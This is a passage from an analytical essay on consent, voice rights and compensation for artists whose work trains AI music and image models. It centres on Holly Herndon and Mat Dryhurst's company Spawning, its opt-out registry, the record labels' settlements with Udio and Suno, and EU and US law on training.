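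Collective control also creates problems. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, Serpentine's account of the project, mentions difficulties with shared decision-making and legal constraints. In any group recording, a chorister who changes her mind can't remove her voice from a performance she sang with thirty other people. UK law requires performers' consent for recording and copying their performances, but it gives them no general right to stop others from imitating their voices, so the choristers depend heavily on the contract.

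*Starmirror*, an installation shown in Berlin and then in Düsseldorf in 2026, let the public take part in recording training data. Herndon told *Scientific American* that she and Dryhurst began with a model of the music of Hildegard von Bingen, a twelfth-century composer who wrote single melodic lines, and added rules so that it would generate harmony in her style. They rearranged the results for human singers, who performed in the installation and invited visitors to sing with them to provide training data. *Dream machine* (2026) describes this as turning training into "a communal ritual". Neither source covers who holds the rights in the visitors' recordings or in the resulting model. As at the *PROTO* ceremonies, visitors know what their singing is for, but that alone doesn't determine who may use the model later.

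### What the law gives a singer

In her launch post for Holly+, Herndon cited *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) as a sign that public figures would keep control over commercial uses of their voices. Ford's advertising agency had licensed a song that Bette Midler was known for and asked her to sing it in a commercial. When her manager declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating the distinctive voice of a widely known singer to sell a product is a tort under California law. Copyright doesn't prevent imitating a voice, so Midler's claim rested on her identity.

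In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the same court ruled against a singer whose voice had been sampled. Sony had licensed a phrase from an old Debra Laws record for a Jennifer Lopez single, and Laws sued over the use of her voice. The judges considered this a dispute about a copyrighted recording, which her record company had the right to license. A singer in California may therefore have a better claim against someone who imitates her than against someone who samples her with her label's permission. This supports Herndon and Dryhurst's view that the two practices need different rules, though courts distinguished them long before anyone trained a voice model.

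*Midler* protects only distinctive, widely known voices, so it would do little for the session singer. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, does not require fame, but it is only a state law. It gives every individual a property right in their voice, including simulations that listeners can readily identify. It also lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice without authorisation, and record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed to them exclusively.

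The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate in 2024 and in both houses of Congress in April 2025. The 2025 bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would bar people from selling the right itself while alive, but adults could license a digital replica for up to ten years at a time through a signed contract describing the intended uses.

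Those limits address the danger Herndon warned about in 2023. A right to refuse does little to protect someone who has already signed it away, and many people have signed very broad releases. In *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing*, Mundy (2026) asks what would happen if companies used such releases to make deepfakes, and cites the contestants' form for *America's Got Talent*.

### What the record labels agreed with Udio and Suno

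The large record companies sued the song generators Udio and Suno in 2024 for training on their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The agreements made the former opponents business partners and provided for new services in 2026, using models trained on licensed music.

Under the Universal deal, artists choose whether to take part, and users can't take what they make off Udio's platform. Holly+ let users release their tracks anywhere, as Herndon wanted. Suno let only paying customers download songs, with limits. Warner promised that its artists and songwriters would decide whether and how new AI songs used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That promise covered what the generator produced, but it was less clear whether artists could also stop Warner from licensing existing recordings for training,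 because labels usually own the recordings.

The companies haven't published the rates for these deals, so nobody can calculate how the money from a sale would be divided, as they can with Holly+. Holly+ is more generous to users and far more open about its terms. The labels' deals could reach many more musicians, but a share of the money is subject to each artist's existing contract before the artist receives any of it.

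### Tracing a song back to its training data

Paying for the use of a named voice is fairly simple. If a user picks Herndon's voice from a menu, the service can record the choice and pay her. Payment is harder when a user asks for "a sad disco song" without naming an artist, because the model's parameters reflect all its training data at once. To pay the right people, the service would need to know which recordings influenced the result.

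One way to define that influence is to imagine training the model again without a particular recording. If z is the recording and y is the generated song, then:

influence of z on y = error(y, model trained without z) − error(y, full model)

"Error" here means how badly a model predicts the song. A large positive number means that the recording helped the model produce it. Calculating this number directly would take far too much computation, because a catalogue of a million recordings would require a million extra training runs, so researchers estimate it. Some calculate how the model's settings would probably shift if a recording were missing. Others adjust a trained model so that it predicts the generated song less well, then look for training recordings that it also predicts less well.

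These estimates can produce a ranking, but it is hard to verify because that requires the retraining the method was supposed to avoid. If a song appears in the training data twice, each copy may also score close to zero even if the song had a large influence, because removing one copy changes little while the other remains. Averaging over many combinations of recordings treats duplicates more fairly but takes even more computation. An outside musician usually can't run any of these tests, because the tests require access to the model and its training data.

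Matching programs, which are cheaper, compare a finished song with a catalogue. They can find close copies, though some miss most of them, as the test of MixAudio showed. They measure resemblance, not influence. Two songs can sound alike because both follow a common style, and a recording can shape a model without sounding much like any one song the model produces. A watermark, an inaudible signal hidden in generated audio, can identify the generator that made a song but doesn't normally reveal which training recordings the generator drew on.

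A service could avoid the measurement problem by paying everyone in the training data according to a fixed rule, such as an equal share or a rate per minute of audio. That would be practical for 15 choirs who sang from the same songbook. In a catalogue of millions of songs, an equal share might give each musician very little, and a rate per minute would pay the same for an obscure song as for a hit of the same length.

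## Consent to training and the company named Spawning

Paying musicians after a model has learned from them is difficult, so Herndon and Dryhurst also tried to give artists a say before training starts. On 14 September 2022 they launched a company for this purpose, Spawning, with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the founders of the software studio WolfBear. In The Ezra Klein Show's *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence* (2024), Herndon said the word "spawning" had "mutated even further into an organization", whose task was to work out "data manners" for AI training.

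The company's plans help explain Herndon's launch-day worry that confusing spawning with sampling would derail the discussion of fair rules. Sampling disputes usually begin after a record comes out, when an owner recognises a passage and pursues whoever used it. Dryhurst told Input that he didn't want to make tools for takedown notices and "copyright hell", and doubted that they would work. He wanted artists to state their wishes once, in a database that AI developers would consult before training.

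The idea came from music, but the company's first tools dealt with images. Image generators were drawing the most public controversy in 2022, and anyone could inspect one of the main datasets behind them. Have I Been Trained, the company's first website, let people search LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion captioned images that Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion. Source+, then in beta, was a proposed standard for recording whether artists wanted to opt in or out, and the founders meant it to cover music and writing too. Musicians had no comparable index. Details of Suno's training emerged through a German lawsuit, but musicians still can't look up whether the company used their albums.

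Dryhurst was mainly concerned about living, mid-career artists with a recognisable style. He had no wish to stop people asking for a McDonald's in the style of Rembrandt, since, as he told Input, "Rembrandt is dead."

### From an artist's search to a developer's filter

LAION-5B is a table with billions of rows, each giving the web address of an image rather than the image itself, along with a caption and scores such as how well the two match. As Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains, a developer who wants to train on it runs a program that downloads the file at each address. The program gets each image directly from the server that stores it and never opens the web page where the image appeared, so it misses any notice the artist put there.

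Suppose an illustrator searches Have I Been Trained and finds copies of one drawing on her portfolio site, on the art-sharing site ArtStation and on a stranger's blog. She adds all three to the company's Do Not Train Registry. The registry stores the files' addresses because the download program uses them. A fourth copy elsewhere generally needs its own entry. According to Spawning's *ai.txt*, the company automatically opts out exact duplicates, but a cropped or resized copy is not an exact duplicate.

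Spawning offers a software package called Data Diligence that checks each address against the registry during download and filters out those whose owners have refused. Developers choose whether to install it, and they have to run it again for each new model because artists can change their minds. A developer who saved the images years ago could train on them again without checking the registry. Opting out also does not change a model already trained on the drawing.

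Other kinds of notice have the same weakness. A website can send a "no AI" message along with each image, and img2dataset, the most common download program, obeys these messages by default, but its users can switch that off, as Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* acknowledges. The company compares the available methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but cover most of the sandwich when stacked.

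Kudurru, another of Spawning's tools, relies less on goodwill. When it detects a scraper (a program that downloads files in bulk), the website can withhold the requested image or send a different one, such as a platypus instead of a cactus. Kudurru protects images only on websites that use it, and only from scrapers it recognises.

Dryhurst acknowledged to VentureBeat that the system could be bypassed, since "technically anyone could scrape the web". He was counting on most people using a few models from large organisations, and he thought those organisations had no reason to ignore a ready-made list of artists' wishes.

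### Stability AI's promise

In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would exclude opted-out works from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Dryhurst said in MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) that artists had "around a couple of weeks" to register, but the deadline did not pass until 3 March 2023. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he believed there was "no legal reason" for the step and that he was curious how models trained on different datasets would compare.

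Days after the deadline, Spawning announced that it had collected opt-outs for 80 million works. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that a little over 40,000 came from individuals using Have I Been Trained, and more than 79 million came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. Individuals therefore accounted for about one opt-out in 2,000.

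The total is about 1.4% of LAION-5B. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* put it at about 3%, because it counted only the two billion or so images that Stable Diffusion had used. The total is a poor measure of how many artists objected, since companies made most of the decisions. Shutterstock, for example, was already licensing images to OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to keep its pictures out of a free dataset.

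There seems to be no public evidence of whether Stability AI kept its promise to remove opted-out works from its training data. In May 2023 the company told a US House hearing that it "will honor opt-out requests" in upcoming releases (Stability AI, 2023). Spawning listed it among the partners receiving artists' permissions, so it probably had the list of opted-out works. But it released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 without publishing an inventory of the training images. An artist might show that the company broke its promise if the model reproduced a picture she had opted out, but she would learn nothing if it didn't, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

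### Who has to do the work

Many artists objected to opt-outs on principle. Karla Ortiz, an artist and board member of the Concept Art Association, told MIT Technology Review that under such a system "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy its existing dataset and models.

AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, an essay written after the 80 million count, adds an estimate of the labour that opting out would take. If artists spent a minute removing each of 100 million images, their time would be worth $25 million at $15 an hour, about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised. The essay blames the developers, not the people who built the opt-out tool, because the developers profit from the generators and leave artists to do the unpaid work of objecting.

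By the same arithmetic, the 40,000 individual opt-outs took about 670 hours and cost artists $10,000. Hardly any of the predicted labour took place, partly because platforms opted out their collections in bulk. The essay gives two other reasons, both more convincing than indifference among artists: many didn't know that developers were using their work, and those who did had to upload their pictures one at a time.

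The founders replied that the EU's 2019 copyright directive prohibits companies from training on opted-out content, and the site added their point to the essay as an update. This is a fair answer to the essay's claim that no law requires developers to respect opt-outs, but it doesn't address the complaint about unpaid work, which would apply even if every developer complied. Spawning later reduced that work. Artists can select many images at once or register a whole website, and a browser extension lets them mark copies that other people have posted, though they still have to find those copies.

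Herndon has never presented the opt-out as an ideal. She told The Ezra Klein Show that developers should have asked permission from the start, "but that's not how things played out". She hoped that once opting out was standard, people could build a market in which artists are paid to opt in.

A reader commenting under the essay points out a gap that matters more for spawning as Herndon and Dryhurst define it. Someone can take a model whose makers respected every opt-out and fine-tune it at home, training it a little further on a small set of one illustrator's drawings so that it imitates her. That person doesn't need LAION-5B and has no reason to check the registry. The opt-out tools were therefore aimed mostly at general models, in which any one artist's work is a tiny part of the training data. They did much less about models made to imitate a particular artist, which are the clearest cases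 of spawning.

### Did more artists opt in?

At the launch, Dryhurst predicted that "more will ultimately opt in than out", and Mostaque expected the same. Spawning does not appear to have published a count of opt-ins, so the prediction is still untested.

The 80 million opt-outs aren't a fair test of it either, though they look bad for it. Artists who were happy to be in LAION-5B were probably in it already and had no reason to tell anyone. Dryhurst had also set a condition, that artists and developers would first have to "establish a common respect", and the lawsuits that followed suggest that they didn't.

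Meyer said the art schools he spoke to reported that most of their students wanted nothing to do with generative AI, while about 20% wanted to learn it because they expected to need it at work. This is indirect evidence about willingness to contribute training data, since it concerns using AI, but students who refuse even to use a generator seem unlikely to volunteer their pictures for training one.

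### Starting from the public domain

By 2024 the company was focusing more on training data that nobody would need to opt out of. Its new platform, Source.Plus, reused the name of its proposed standard and let developers download images in bulk. Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* describes a starting collection of nearly 40 million images, either in the public domain or under CC0, a licence by which owners give up their rights. Spawning stored the images itself so that downloads wouldn't cost the museums and libraries that had published them money. It also planned paid collections for which artists would set their own prices.

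Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Spawning released a dataset of 12.4 million public-domain and CC0 images with machine-written captions, drawn from Wikimedia Commons, cultural institutions and the nature website iNaturalist. Spawning also began private tests of Public Diffusion, an image generator trained only on such images. Nick Padgett, who worked on the model, says in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* that the company had planned this from the start. The team first had to build the tools for consent and assemble the images.

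Public Diffusion was an image counterpart to the general music model that Herndon plans. An illustrator would fine-tune it on her drawings, sell subscriptions to the resulting "style plug-in", and keep most of the fee. Her drawings would be the only copyrighted work in the model's training data. Padgett points out that an artist's plug-in for an ordinary generator also draws on many other modern artists, whose styles can leak into the results. He therefore considered Public Diffusion's lack of modern styles an advantage.

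It also had a drawback. Meyer found only about ten corgis in the dataset, too few for the model to understand a request for one. He cited research suggesting that about 600 images are enough to teach a model something new, and imagined a group of anime artists pooling their drawings, training a plug-in and sharing the income.

Using public-domain data addresses copyright better than it addresses consent. A painter who died in 1890 never agreed to AI training, and neither did the people in old photographs. Someone who gave up the rights to a picture ten years ago may not have considered AI. Dryhurst's remark about Rembrandt suggests that he accepts this when the artist is long dead, and he has a point, since training can't harm a dead painter's career.

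In *Einstein Gazing at the Water*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio described testing Public Diffusion from mid-December 2024. He often tries to make image generators fail, but felt no need to "defeat the system" this time, because the model contained no data that undermined artists and no child abuse imagery. LAION-5B's makers had withdrawn that dataset a year earlier, after Stanford researchers found that it linked to such imagery, and later issued a cleaned version.

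Meyer hoped to release the model in 2025 for everyone to fine-tune, own and use commercially, but Spawning does not appear to have done so. Spawning's datasets on Hugging Face, a site for AI models and data, show no update after July 2025. The catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* records a new feature for Have I Been Trained in September 2025, then describes the site as under maintenance. It is unclear whether the registry is working in late 2026. If it isn't, the illustrator's three entries have no effect, because a developer's filter cannot look them up.

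Spawning designed ai.txt, a file that an artist can put on her own website and that download programs can read before they take an image. The file would remain there if the company closed. It resembles robots.txt, the older file that tells search engines which pages they may visit, but robots.txt is usually read only when someone compiles an index, so an artist who added it after finding her work in LAION-5B would be too late. Few publishers have adopted ai.txt. */ai.txt*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, found the file on 4 of 502 sites.

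In The Culture Journalist's *Opinionated software*, Dryhurst later discussed what running the start-up taught him about the limits of copyright debates. He also argued that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are critical to artists' creative control as a few companies come to dominate AI. This position is in tension with the registry, because open models let artists make plug-ins on their own terms but also let strangers fine-tune on an artist's work without asking.

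### Does the law require permission?

In the European Union, companies can generally copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that opt-outs don't affect, and in 2024 a Hamburg court applied it to LAION when a photographer sued over the copying of his picture. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs.

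This gives Spawning's approach a legal basis, which Stability AI's promise did not, but it does not settle which notices count. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists at least ten competing methods, which sometimes contradict each other. European law may also come to require more than honouring opt-outs. If the Munich ruling against OpenAI survives appeal, a developer whose model memorises a work could need a licence even if the owner never objected.

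The United States has no equivalent opt-out. Training without permission is legal if it counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case, partly by asking how far the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the original's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that such training would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. His reasoning is close to Herndon's point about unlimited output, because a model can cause this harm without reproducing anyone's sentences.

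On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) explains that the court held this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI. Developers of music and image generators can therefore still argue fair use. A registry entry has little legal force of its own in the United States, because developers may ignore it if training is fair use and need permission even without it if training is not.
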